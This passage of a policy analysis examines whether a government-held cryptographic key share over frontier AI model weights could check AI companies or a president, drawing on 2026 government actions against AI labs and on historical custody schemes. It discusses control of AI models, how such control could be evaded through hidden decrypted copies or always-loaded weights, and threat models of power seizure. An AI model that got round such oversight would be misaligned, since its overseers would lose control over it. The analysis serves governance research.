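Some secrecy can be justified. Publishing in detail which hacking skills trigger a review could help attackers, and the NSA could hardly explain an encryption weakness publicly while asking companies to keep it secret. But officials could have withheld the technical details and still published who decides, how quickly, and how a company can appeal. Lutnick's letter of 12 June contained no facts for Anthropic to respond to.

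The courts were too slow to help with the shorter restrictions. Lin's first order came 22 days after the Defense Department notified Anthropic, which is fast for a federal court, but the Fable directive lasted only 18 days. If an official with a key share blocked a launch for two or three weeks, the company would probably regain use of its model before a judge ruled, but by then it could have lost a large customer or agreed to a concession.

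The D.C. Circuit had time to consider the designation, but left it in force for more than six months while doing so, then deferred to the department's judgement about the risk. The 180-day removal deadline had expired about three weeks before the ruling. A court might be less deferential about a key share, because using one could stop a company from serving customers outside the department. Hegseth was deciding what the department would use in its own systems, where officials usually have wide discretion.

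### Did the restrictions improve security?

The evidence is weakest for the Fable directive. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on older and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of them could find the same flaws and reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Taking Fable offline therefore denied foreign spies very little but deprived people defending computer systems of a powerful tool. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also reported that government testers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

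The directive led to a better block on the reported technique, but the new classifier also wrongly stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could probably have made the same change with the model still running, although the administration would reply that the company had not taken the problem seriously until officials acted.

OpenAI's limited release gave officials about two more weeks to test GPT-5.6 before wide release. The extra time could have been valuable, but no public evidence shows that officials found anything important. Replacing Claude ended the Defense Department's dependence on Anthropic, a supplier it no longer trusted. The department could have done this by letting the contracts end, without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

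The cryptography pause has the strongest security case of the four. The danger was specific and came from the companies' own findings, and a stolen result could do irreversible damage. It is too early to tell whether the pause has worked.

### What a required share would have changed

In all four episodes, officials mainly wanted something that a key share does not directly control. Hegseth wanted different contract terms, Lutnick wanted to exclude users by nationality, the White House wanted a say over OpenAI's customers, and the NSA wanted to stop a line of research. Officials cannot use a key share to block Canadian users while allowing American ones, or to block mathematics questions while allowing requests for recipes.

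Commerce allowed Mythos 5 back for selected organisations but kept Fable 5 offline. If both run from the same weights, a custodian with a key share could not have used it to unlock one and keep the other locked. The custodian would also have needed control over the software that runs the model, including the safeguards and the list of customers.

Lutnick's letter was also more powerful than a basic key share. Both models were already running when it arrived, so withholding a key share would have stopped them only if their permissions expired. Anthropic's staff obeyed the letter, so it took effect within hours.

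With hourly renewals, an official could have had the same effect without the staff's cooperation. That would matter if a company refused to comply, but none refused to take a model offline or limit its release in these episodes. The American government can already stop a commercial service quickly, at least when the company obeys. This weakens the argument from April that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing its first Mythos model widely.

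A share would have been useful in these disputes mainly as leverage. If the Defense Department had held a required share in February, Anthropic would have had to consider that the department could also block its next model or data centre. That would have threatened all of Anthropic's business, not just the work with the government and its contractors that the actual designations threatened.

This is an inference about what officials might have done, but the record does show them attaching conditions to a model's return, backing a voluntary scheme with a threat and, if Lin is right, punishing a company for its public criticism. Just Security noted that some people also suspected Commerce had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Defense Department. No public document yet proves a connection, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests officials had broader worries about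 powerful models.

The companies' responses are relevant to the chance that a company yields to officials, which was *y* in the earlier model of the two risks. Anthropic disabled its models on the day Commerce told it to, OpenAI limited its release on request, and three companies reportedly paused their research. The one refusal came when officials wanted fewer limits on using AI for surveillance and weapons, a demand much closer to those that would matter in a seizure of power. But only one company made that decision, and nine months later it was still in court over the consequences.

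No company executive is known to have tried to use a frontier model to take power in 2026, so the year's events do not show whether a key share would restrain company leaders. They do show a gap in the government's present methods. The Fable directive was about foreign nationals, so it would not have stopped an American chief executive from running the model privately inside the company, and neither would an agreement about which customers get GPT-5.6. A key share required to load the model might have prevented this, if the custodian had refused to let the model load.

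## Earlier cases: encryption escrow, nuclear custody, the internet root and U.S. Steel

Older cases suggest how officials behave once they have lasting control over something other people want to use. The US government has kept keys to private telephones, held nuclear weapons apart from its own armed forces, shared control of missiles with Britain, approved every change to the internet's central address list and taken a veto over a steel company. Only the steel veto restrains a company's leaders, so these cases are better evidence about the officials than about the people a key share would be meant to stop.

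### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an algorithm designed by the NSA but leave the government a way to listen. Police and intelligence agencies feared that cheap, strong encryption would soon make wiretaps useless.

Each chip had a permanent 80-bit key, split into two components much like the master key in the worked example, but using binary digits. The key has a 0 where the components match and a 1 where they differ, so a key of 1011 could be split into 0110 and 1101. In its 1994 announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice explained that knowing one component made decryption no more feasible than knowing neither.

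NIST, part of the Commerce Department, held one component of each chip's permanent key, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division held the other. During a call, the chip transmitted its serial number and the call's temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key. An agency with a wiretap could read the serial number, ask both offices for their components, rebuild the permanent key and listen.

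Each office therefore held a required share, but the scheme was still escrow because the two offices together could decrypt any call without the owner. A regulator today could truthfully say that its share of a model's key was useless by itself, even if a second agency held the only other share needed.

Splitting the key protected against a dishonest clerk or a burglary at one office, but it gave very little protection against a president, who could dismiss both the commerce secretary and the treasury secretary. The Justice Department said it had chosen the two offices because they could safeguard sensitive information and respond quickly to wiretaps. Those were sensible reasons, but neither ability makes a custodian more likely to refuse an improper request from above.

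The safeguards also came from within the executive branch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *doj_escrow_intercept.procedures* (1994) required the department to check that an agency had legal authority for its wiretap and lost the ability to decrypt when the surveillance ended. The department also oversaw the FBI, the most likely user of the keys. Under the procedures, a violation was not grounds for excluding evidence from a trial. Justice officials saw no need for legislation on escrow, according to *Alert–Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994), an account of the February 1994 briefing. A later attorney general could therefore have rewritten the rules without asking Congress.

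Officials came to see the choice of escrow agents as a problem. NIST told the Senate in written answers that a working group was looking for alternatives outside the Cabinet departments. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that the administration would consider private escrow agents for future systems. By then the original scheme was unlikely to succeed.

The notice adopting the standard, in the Federal Register (1994), reported that nearly all comments from industry and individuals had opposed it. Commenters raised concerns about privacy, the secret algorithm and the effect on American companies' competitiveness. Many complained that they could not judge a system whose details the government had not announced, including who would hold the keys. The notice also recorded that one member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free".

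Clipper was also voluntary, so criminals could buy something else. The administration hoped to win the market by keeping export controls on rival products. The February 1994 account says officials described this plan bluntly at the briefing. But foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held in Washington, and American companies did not want to make one product for home and another for abroad.

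Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to keep the encryption and defeat the escrow. The receiving chip checked the escrow data with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random data until some passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, and then make an encrypted call that the government could not decrypt with its key components. Attested key release depends on much more complicated checks, and a company trying to get around them would have far more resources than one researcher.

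Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones, and by 1996 the chip had failed commercially. The administration proposed other forms of key escrow for several more years before it relaxed most export controls on encryption in 2000. No known record shows NIST and the Treasury releasing a key for a real wiretap, so the scheme ended before anyone could learn whether the two offices would refuse an improper request.

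### Civilian custody of nuclear weapons

For a few years, the Atomic Energy Commission kept US nuclear weapons out of military custody. Congress created the commission, made up of five civilians, in 1946. On 1 January 1947, the commission took over the army's nuclear weapons and the factories that made them. The armed forces could plan and train for nuclear war, but they had to get the bombs from the commission.

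The commission had no lawful veto over the president, who could order it to deliver weapons to the military. Its custody prevented a general from using a bomb without the president's approval, so it acted like a required key share only against the armed forces.

The design of early bombs made the separation practical. Their nuclear core came in a removable capsule, and the bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. The commission could therefore let the air force store complete bomb casings at its bases while keeping the capsules itself.

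The need to keep weapons ready for use eroded this arrangement over twenty years. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) is the main official record, although censors removed exact numbers in many places, according to a historian's guide of the same title from The President and the Bomb.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 1947 | The commission takes custody of all weapons |
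| July 1948 | President Truman refuses the military's request for custody, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin |
| April 1951 | Truman transfers nine capsules to the air force during the Korean War |
| September 1952 | Truman accepts that the armed forces should hold weapons overseas, and those at home that they need for readiness |
| June 1953 | President Eisenhower authorises the military to hold capsules to match the casings already overseas |
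| 1955–1959 | Eisenhower extends military custody to weapons at bases in the United States, and finally to the most powerful ones |
| 1967 | President Johnson orders the transfer of the remaining finished weapons |

The military's case was reasonable at each step. Crews had to collect capsules from a few storage sites before they could attack, and those sites were targets. A delay of many hours seemed tolerable when the Soviet Union had no bombs, but reckless once Soviet bombers could reach American airfields. Missiles later cut the warning time to minutes.

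Civilian custody also became harder as the stockpile grew. The country had about 50 bombs in 1948, when Truman refused to give the military custody of them, and more than 31,000 by 1967, spread over several continents. A small civilian agency could not have kept its own people beside all of them. In the 1950s the commission had already resorted to naming military officers as its representatives at some bases, so members of the organisation it was supposed to restrain were holding weapons on its behalf.

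A change in weapon design weakened the commission's control as much as any presidential order did. From the late 1950s, new weapons had the nuclear core sealed inside, which made them quicker to use and easier to maintain. The commission could no longer withhold the core separately, so it had to keep the whole weapon or give up control of it. An AI company could weaken a regulator's key share in a similar way by redesigning its systems for speed, so that the weights stayed permanently loaded and nobody had to ask for the key.

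Electronic locks restored some control. Members of Congress and scientists who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found American bombs on allied aircraft with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for weapons in Europe, so that crews would need a code from higher command. A code could be sent to a base in minutes, while a capsule took longer to deliver.

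Even a code gives little control if the people it is meant to restrain can choose it. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US air force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until the 1970s because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launches. The air force has denied using such a code.

### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States solved the problem of speed differently. The Americans deployed 60 Thor missiles in eastern England between 1958 and 1963, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Project Emily Display to be Unveiled* (2009). They transferred the first squadron of 15 to the Royal Air Force in June 1959. British crews operated the missiles while American personnel controlled the nuclear warheads, according to the SAC Museum's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor*.

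The British and American governments agreed in February 1958 that any launch would need a joint decision. A British officer's key controlled the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missile as a nuclear weapon without the other. American law barred the government from handing its warheads to an ally, and British ministers wanted to assure Parliament that nobody could fire the missiles from English soil without their consent.

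Of the older cases, this is the closest to a required share. No single leader could dismiss both officers, a safeguard Clipper lacked. If the president had ordered a launch and the prime minister had refused, the British officer's career would have depended on obeying the prime minister.

The officers worked at the same site, so joint control added little delay. A Thor took about 15 minutes to prepare for launch whether or not two people had to turn keys. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, British crews brought nearly all 60 missiles to readiness while keeping the two-key rule. Civilian custody had slowed the American military because the weapon and its custodian were in a different place from the crew.

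But the American officers carried their keys on a British base, where enough British servicemen could have taken a key by force. In a cryptographic scheme, the custodian can keep the share hundreds of miles from the company's data centre.

Both governments could accept a mutual veto partly because neither depended on Thor. Each had its own bombers and nuclear weapons, so a refusal by one would have disabled the 60 missiles but left the other free to use the rest of its forces. An American AI company asked to accept an allied government's veto over its best model would be giving up much more. Thor was always a stopgap, and the arrangement ended in August 1963, after longer-range missiles based in the United States had made it unnecessary. Neither side is known to have withdrawn because of the other's key.

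### Approving changes to the internet's root

The *root zone file* is the internet's list of top-level domains, such as .com, .fr for France and .cn for China. For each domain, it gives the addresses of the servers used to look up names ending in that domain. If someone deleted .fr from the file, websites with .fr addresses would gradually become unreachable for most of the world.

Until 2016, every change to the file needed approval from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. A slide presentation by NTIA (2014) describes the process. The organisation running a domain sent its request to ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names. ICANN checked the request and sent NTIA an automated email. NTIA verified that ICANN had followed the procedures, then authorised the company Verisign to edit the file.

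NTIA called this role "clerical and administrative" and "judgment free" regarding the content of a change. The European internet registry RIPE NCC says an NTIA employee approved a change by confirming that ICANN had followed its documented policy.

NTIA's legal power was much greater than its routine role suggested. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, quotes a 1998 contract amendment that required the root's operator to request written direction from a US official before "making or rejecting" any change. NTIA's consent was therefore necessary, but in the normal process it was not sufficient, because NTIA waited for ICANN to propose a change and Verisign had to carry it out.

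No known record shows NTIA refusing a change that ICANN had properly submitted. It came closest at an earlier stage of the process, in August 2005, when, after thousands of complaints, its head asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx domain for pornography. Other governments also objected, and ICANN rejected the domain in 2007. ICANN reversed that decision in March 2011, and NTIA authorised the addition the next month, although the US government had opposed it.

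The lack of refusals by NTIA is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. NTIA had awarded ICANN's contract and had to approve its requests, so ICANN had reason to avoid sending it anything that would provoke a confrontation. Still, the outcome of the .xxx dispute counts in NTIA's favour, because NTIA had a lawful way to block a domain it disliked and did not use it.

Other governments objected to this power even without an example of its abuse. IP-Watch's *US will not give up oversight of internet domain name root zone* (2008) pointed out that the US government had to approve changes for the domains of France, China and Iran. In 2005, just before a United Nations summit where countries pressed for sovereignty over their own domains, NTIA said it would keep "its historic role". The Commerce Department again said it had no plans to hand management of the root zone file to ICANN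 in a 2008 statement carried by CircleID.

The US government had said since 1998 that it intended to give up its oversight of the internet root eventually. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the extent of American internet surveillance, and other countries became even less willing to accept Washington's special role. NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would give up the role. Its approval power had never been of much practical use, and keeping it gave a good argument to governments that wanted the United Nations to run the internet.

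In answers to questions about the plan, NTIA (2014) said it would not accept a proposal that replaced it with another government or an intergovernmental organisation. It was unusual for officials to give up a government veto on the condition that no other officials receive it.

Removing NTIA's approval step was technically easy. ICANN and Verisign's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal* described running a second copy of the whole system, with new credentials, that would check who had sent a request but would not require NTIA's approval. NTIA (2016) reported that in a 90-day parallel test, the system produced the root zone file safely without that approval. Four US states unsuccessfully asked a federal court to stop the transfer, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

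The root also has a real threshold scheme, and no government has a share in it. Since 2010 ICANN has signed the root's data so that computers can detect forgeries. The main signing key stays in protected hardware at two American sites. To use it at either site, ICANN needs at least three of seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, each of whom has the key to a box containing a smart card. Under the original rules, no one from ICANN, Verisign or the Commerce Department could be one of these volunteers.

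The volunteers meet about four times a year, and each meeting normally produces enough signatures for three months. That schedule leaves time for travel, witnesses and mishaps. In February 2020, the lock on a safe jammed and delayed a ceremony by several days while a locksmith drilled it open, but the internet kept working because it still had signatures from the previous ceremony. A similar delay would be much more serious for a company waiting to restart its main AI model.

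### The president's veto at U.S. Steel

A *golden share* gives a government special rights over a company regardless of how much of the company it owns. Britain introduced them in the 1980s to keep some control over state industries it was selling. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) write in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that the U.S. Steel deal was apparently the first in which American officials reviewing a foreign investment required one.

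President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump reopened the case and approved the purchase in June, after Nippon promised more investment and agreed to the golden share. Trump got the veto because he controlled an approval that both companies badly wanted. Officials could similarly seek a key share to a model's weights when an AI company needs their approval.

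The companies' full agreement with the government is secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026), but U.S. Steel had to publish its amended corporate charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025), a hostile commentary on the deal, reprints the charter article that lists what the company may not do without the government's written consent.

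| Subject | What needs consent | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Closing, idling or selling them | Until June 2027 for Granite City in Illinois and June 2035 for the others; temporary idling and emergencies exempt |
| Investment | Reducing, waiving or delaying promised spending | Depends on the company receiving its permits |
| Identity | Changing the name, leaving Pittsburgh or moving the legal home abroad | No end date |
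| Prices | Selling at an average below 85% of a market index | Measured over six months |
| Pay | Cutting employees' base salaries | Until June 2030 |
| Acquisitions | Buying a significant American competitor or a supplier's competitor | No end date |
| Supplies | Major changes in where it gets raw materials and steel | Exempt if meant to benefit the company or its customers |
| Foreign aid | Accepting direct assistance from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from Japanese state banks and research aid exempt |
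| Trade cases | Ignoring the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations | No end date |
| Charter | Changing these terms | Exceptions in the secret agreement |

The charter makes any such decision "null and void" without the president's consent. The government can block these decisions, but it cannot use the share to order a new mill or run the company. The government also has the right to appoint one director.

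The veto is unusually personal. U.S. Steel's charter requires the consent of Trump or a designee "at any time when Donald J. Trump is serving as President", and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belonged to whoever was president, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's wording.

In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump wrote that he held the share. In it, he named a Commerce under secretary to exercise his consent rights and appointed a lawyer from the same department as the government's director. Both appointments last while the men work for the government, "unless I direct otherwise". Officials may exercise day-to-day control, but they have no protection if they disagree with the president.

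Officials reportedly used the veto within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel announced it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision on 19 September. The Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reported that the White House then took credit for blocking the original plan with "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". U.S. Steel would not discuss the claim and said it had found a way to keep supplying the plant.

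It was unclear whether the charter covered the company's plan. The charter forbids "idling" the plant, and a plant where workers are paid but no steel is processed might or might not count as idle. The steelworkers' union accused the company of trying to evade its commitments, while the company said it was complying fully. No known court ruling settled the question, because the company backed down first. A key share is less ambiguous, since a machine either gets the key or does not, but most of the bargaining would concern matters as vague as this one.

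Accounts of the share's use also conflict. Axios' *U.S. Steel, one year after the sale to Japan's Nippon Steel* (2026) reported that, according to Nippon, the government had not yet used the share to influence management decisions. That may mean only that Trump never formally refused consent. But if the White House account is accurate, a threat was enough to change a management decision. Nippon had reason to play down the government's influence, and the White House had reason to advertise its defence of an Illinois plant. Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate, partly because neither the agreement nor the exchange with Lutnick is public.

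The golden share has also affected U.S. Steel's workers, who have no part in it. *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law story reprinted by Portside, reported that the share gave the union some job protections before contract talks began and might help it win similar terms from a rival steelmaker. The share also made the company's plans harder to change, which could make it more cautious about wages. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, called the share a "wild card" for workers under a president not committed to unions. Customers of an AI company would have similar reasons to guess what the custodian of a key share wanted.

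### How often, how fast, and whether a copy exists

Running an AI model makes heavier demands on a custodian than most of these arrangements did.

| Case | What needed officials' participation | How often they had to act | What would happen if someone made a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Decrypting one telephone's calls | Never for a real wiretap, as far as is known | An agency could keep a rebuilt key and go on listening |
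| Atomic Energy Commission | Giving weapons to the military | Rarely at first, then often | Nobody could copy a bomb |
| Thor | Launching a missile | Never in war | A copied key would be useless without access to the site |
| Root zone | Changing the address list | Routinely | A copied list would have no effect unless other computers used it |
| U.S. Steel | Making certain business decisions | Seldom, as far as is known | Nobody could copy a steel mill |
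| AI weights under a required share | Loading or moving the model, or renewing permission | From about 80 to thousands of times a year in the earlier example | A decrypted copy would work without the government's share |

Clipper's workload might have been manageable. American judges approved 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, so even if all of them had involved Clipper telephones, the two offices would have handled about three requests a day. Each request would also have come with a judge's authorisation, which a company's request to load an AI model would lack.

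Approval requirements can weaken when requests are frequent or when they are urgent. NTIA approved changes so routinely that its staff checked procedure and left the content to others. The Atomic Energy Commission rarely faced a decision as important as a wartime transfer of weapons, but the military could not tolerate waiting for one, so presidents moved the weapons into military custody. A frontier AI company needs its model running all day and may also be racing foreign competitors, so it could argue both that approval should be routine and that it cannot wait. A president who feared falling behind China would probably find the second argument as persuasive as Eisenhower found the argument for military readiness.

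The root-signing ceremonies and the Thor keys suggest ways to cope. ICANN does three months of routine work in one meeting, which would suit a stored model better than one whose software changes weekly. The Thor officers were on duty beside the missiles, so they could make joint decisions quickly. Neither arrangement required the custodian to study a stream of technical changes from the party being restrained.

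Copying is a harder problem because a veto over weights can fail without anyone noticing. The Atomic Energy Commission could count its capsules, and a missing one would have started a large search. A company that saved a decrypted copy of a model would still have the encrypted original, and the government's key share would still appear to work. The company might keep requesting the key share on schedule while running the decrypted copy elsewhere.

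Clipper had a milder form of this weakness. A chip's key never changed, so an agency that rebuilt it for one investigation could have decrypted the same telephone's calls for years. To address this, the Justice Department was to check afterwards that the agency could no longer decrypt them. Such a check is possible when the key sits in a few registered machines and the users expect an audit, but it is much harder in a company with hundreds of thousands of AI chips and engineers who can write their own software.

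Copying also makes a single mistake more serious. Truman gave the air force nine nuclear capsules in 1951 and the Atomic Energy Commission kept all the others, but a company that can copy the weights needs approval only once.

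## Which public body could hold the share independently of the president

Truman could hand nuclear capsules to the air force because the Atomic Energy Commission had no lawful way to refuse him. If a key share is meant to restrain a president as well as a company, its custodian needs to be better able to refuse than the commission was. Under American law, that ability depends mainly on who can fire the custodian.

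The last column below is a rough estimate of how long each body would take to handle an unusual request, such as one for permission to load a new model.

| Custodian | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | Who can order the share's use | Main expertise | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | President and Senate | President | President, through the defense secretary | Protecting keys, hacking | Hours |
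| Commerce or Homeland Security | President and Senate | President | President, through the secretary | Testing models; defending infrastructure | Hours to days |
| Independent commission | President and Senate | President, since June 2026 | A majority of commissioners | Whatever it can hire | Days to weeks |
| Industry-funded body | Its members, under a federal agency | Its members and, in some cases, the agency | Its board, unless the agency overrules it | Testing models, if it pays well | Days |
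| Federal court | President and Senate, for life | Congress, by impeachment | A judge, subject to appeal | Weighing evidence | Hours to days |
| Office of Congress | Usually congressional leaders | Congress | Congressional leaders | Audit and research | Days |

### Agencies under the president

The NSA knows the most about guarding keys. It designs the systems that protect the government's secrets, and its staff work around the clock. But its director is a military officer whom the president can dismiss without giving a reason, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025. The NSA could also use models that find software flaws for espionage, which would give it reason to ask for something in return for its consent. In May 2026 Loesel described a reported White House plan to give the NSA and the National Cyber Director first access to new models. The plan would in effect have required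 their approval before release.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience with the models themselves. It has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, and several other leading developers joined in May. But its testers work for the commerce secretary, who took Fable 5 offline in June.

The Department of Homeland Security has a cybersecurity agency that helps defend power grids and other infrastructure. President Trump fired its first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs publicly rejected claims that the presidential election had been rigged. The department also employs tens of thousands of armed officers, which makes it an awkward place to keep a key share meant to guard against a seizure of power.

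Dividing the share between two such departments would repeat the weakness of Clipper's two escrow agents. A department could instead give the share to a career official, whom civil service rules protect from arbitrary dismissal. But the secretary could reassign the job of holding it without firing anyone, and the legal basis of the civil service rules became less certain in June 2026.

### Why a commission no longer solves the problem

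For most of the past century, Congress would probably have created an independent commission. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and its statute let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner, William Humphrey, without claiming any of those grounds. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a court or a legislature, so Congress could limit the president's power to fire commissioners. Dozens of agencies came to have similar protection.

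In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection against removal violated the Constitution, and they overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that other officials can use that power only as the president's subordinates. They concluded that the president must be able to remove these officials at will, so that voters know whom to blame.

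The majority also argued that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, because Congress tends to gain the influence the president loses. The three dissenters answered that the Constitution does not mention removal, that early American practice was mixed, and that the ruling would create chaos for agencies whose status it left unclear.

A commission holding a key share would almost certainly fall under the new rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Using a law passed by Congress to stop a company from loading its own model closely fits that description.

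The ruling also weakens earlier proposals for expert boards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed that if the US government ran a single AGI project, Congress should give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject new training runs. After *Slaughter*, a president who wanted a run to go ahead quickly could probably fire the experts who voted against it.

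The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the one exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold its governors' protection from removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept apart from the president. The Court also held that a governor must receive notice and a hearing before removal, and that judges can keep a governor in office while the case continues.

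A key custodian would need those same protections, but a new commission would probably have to find its own founding-era precedent. The majority in *Slaughter* rejected the most appealing candidate, the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed purchases of government debt. Its members included the chief justice and the vice president, whom the president could not fire from their main jobs, but the majority wrote that the president could still have removed both from the commission.

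The Court left Congress more freedom to protect members of bodies that only investigate and inform from removal by the president. That protection might extend to a commission that logged every key request and reported delays. Such a commission could expose an abuse, but it could not hold the share because it would have no power beyond reporting.

Congress can still write rules about how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the party out of power. Splitting a key share among the commissioners would help enforce such a rule. If five commissioners each held a piece and any four could use the share together, and the president fired two of them, the remaining three could not unlock anything. The president would have to get replacements through the Senate before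 the commission could unlock a new model.

The same rule would help a president who wanted to punish a company, since firing two commissioners would lock the company out of its next model. This danger is realistic, since the National Labor Relations Board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members that January. Over a full term, a president with a friendly Senate could also replace all five commissioners.

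### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

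Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the new body's board, and AI companies would provide most of its funding. At first, companies would volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

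Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted outside testing by a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. According to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration, under which the regulator would report to the SEC. The story said officials had not settled what the tests would involve, how to pay for them or how much control the SEC would have.

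The plan then stalled after a draft order had circulated internally, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. At the event, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

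None of these plans is known to include a key share, but a FINRA-like body would have some advantages as a custodian. It could pay enough to hire engineers who understand the companies' software, and the president would not appoint its staff.

If the SEC could overrule the body's decisions about the key, the president could control those decisions indirectly, because after *Slaughter* the president can almost certainly fire the SEC's commissioners. Removing the SEC's power to overrule the body would create another legal problem, since courts are wary of private organisations that use government power without supervision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and locking a company out of its own model would be at least as drastic as that expulsion.

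The body would also depend on money from the companies it was supposed to restrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but critics worry that those members can drift towards the industry's view. The article, whose authors include former AI chiefs from the NSA and NIST, proposes funding the work of setting safety standards from neutral sources and limiting industry money to shared testing equipment. A body holding a key share would need the same separation of funding. Its board would also need to exclude rival companies, which could profit from delaying a competitor.

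The article warns that the regulator would become a prime target for spies because it would have early access to every company's models. A body that held only required shares would be a less attractive target than one that also tested the models.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against relying on one central regulator. Under its proposal, government would authorise several private bodies, and a company that chose to join one would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. Competition between these bodies might produce better safety standards, but it is poorly suited to key custody because an executive planning to misuse a model would choose the body least likely to refuse to use its share, unless the government assigned companies to custodians and prevented them from switching.

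### Why Congress cannot simply hold the share

Congress could not give one of its committees a required key share because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), even though Congress is the obvious rival to a president and its members answer to voters.

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, a congressional committee could not hold a key share and decide by itself to withhold it. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives reversed that decision by itself, using a power called a legislative veto. The Court struck the power down, holding that when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both houses must pass a measure and present it to the president. A committee that withheld a key would be changing a company's rights without either step. Long use would not protect the arrangement, since the Court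 struck down the legislative veto even though Congress had written nearly 300 of them into law.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) is an obstacle to giving the share to an official who works for Congress. A budget law let the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, decide on spending cuts that the president then had to make. The Court held that the comptroller general could not carry out the law because Congress could remove that official. The same reasoning would exclude a technical office that Congress controlled.

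A 1991 case involved an arrangement even closer to a key share. Congress had handed control of two Washington airports to a regional authority on the condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto its major decisions. The Supreme Court struck down that board too.

Together, these rulings and *Slaughter* leave very little room for an independent custodian. If deciding when to use the share counts as carrying out the law, the president must be able to fire the custodian, and Congress cannot have that power. The law is less settled for offices tied to both branches. The Supreme Court let Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office inside the Library of Congress, keep working while she challenged her removal, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order did not decide who was right.

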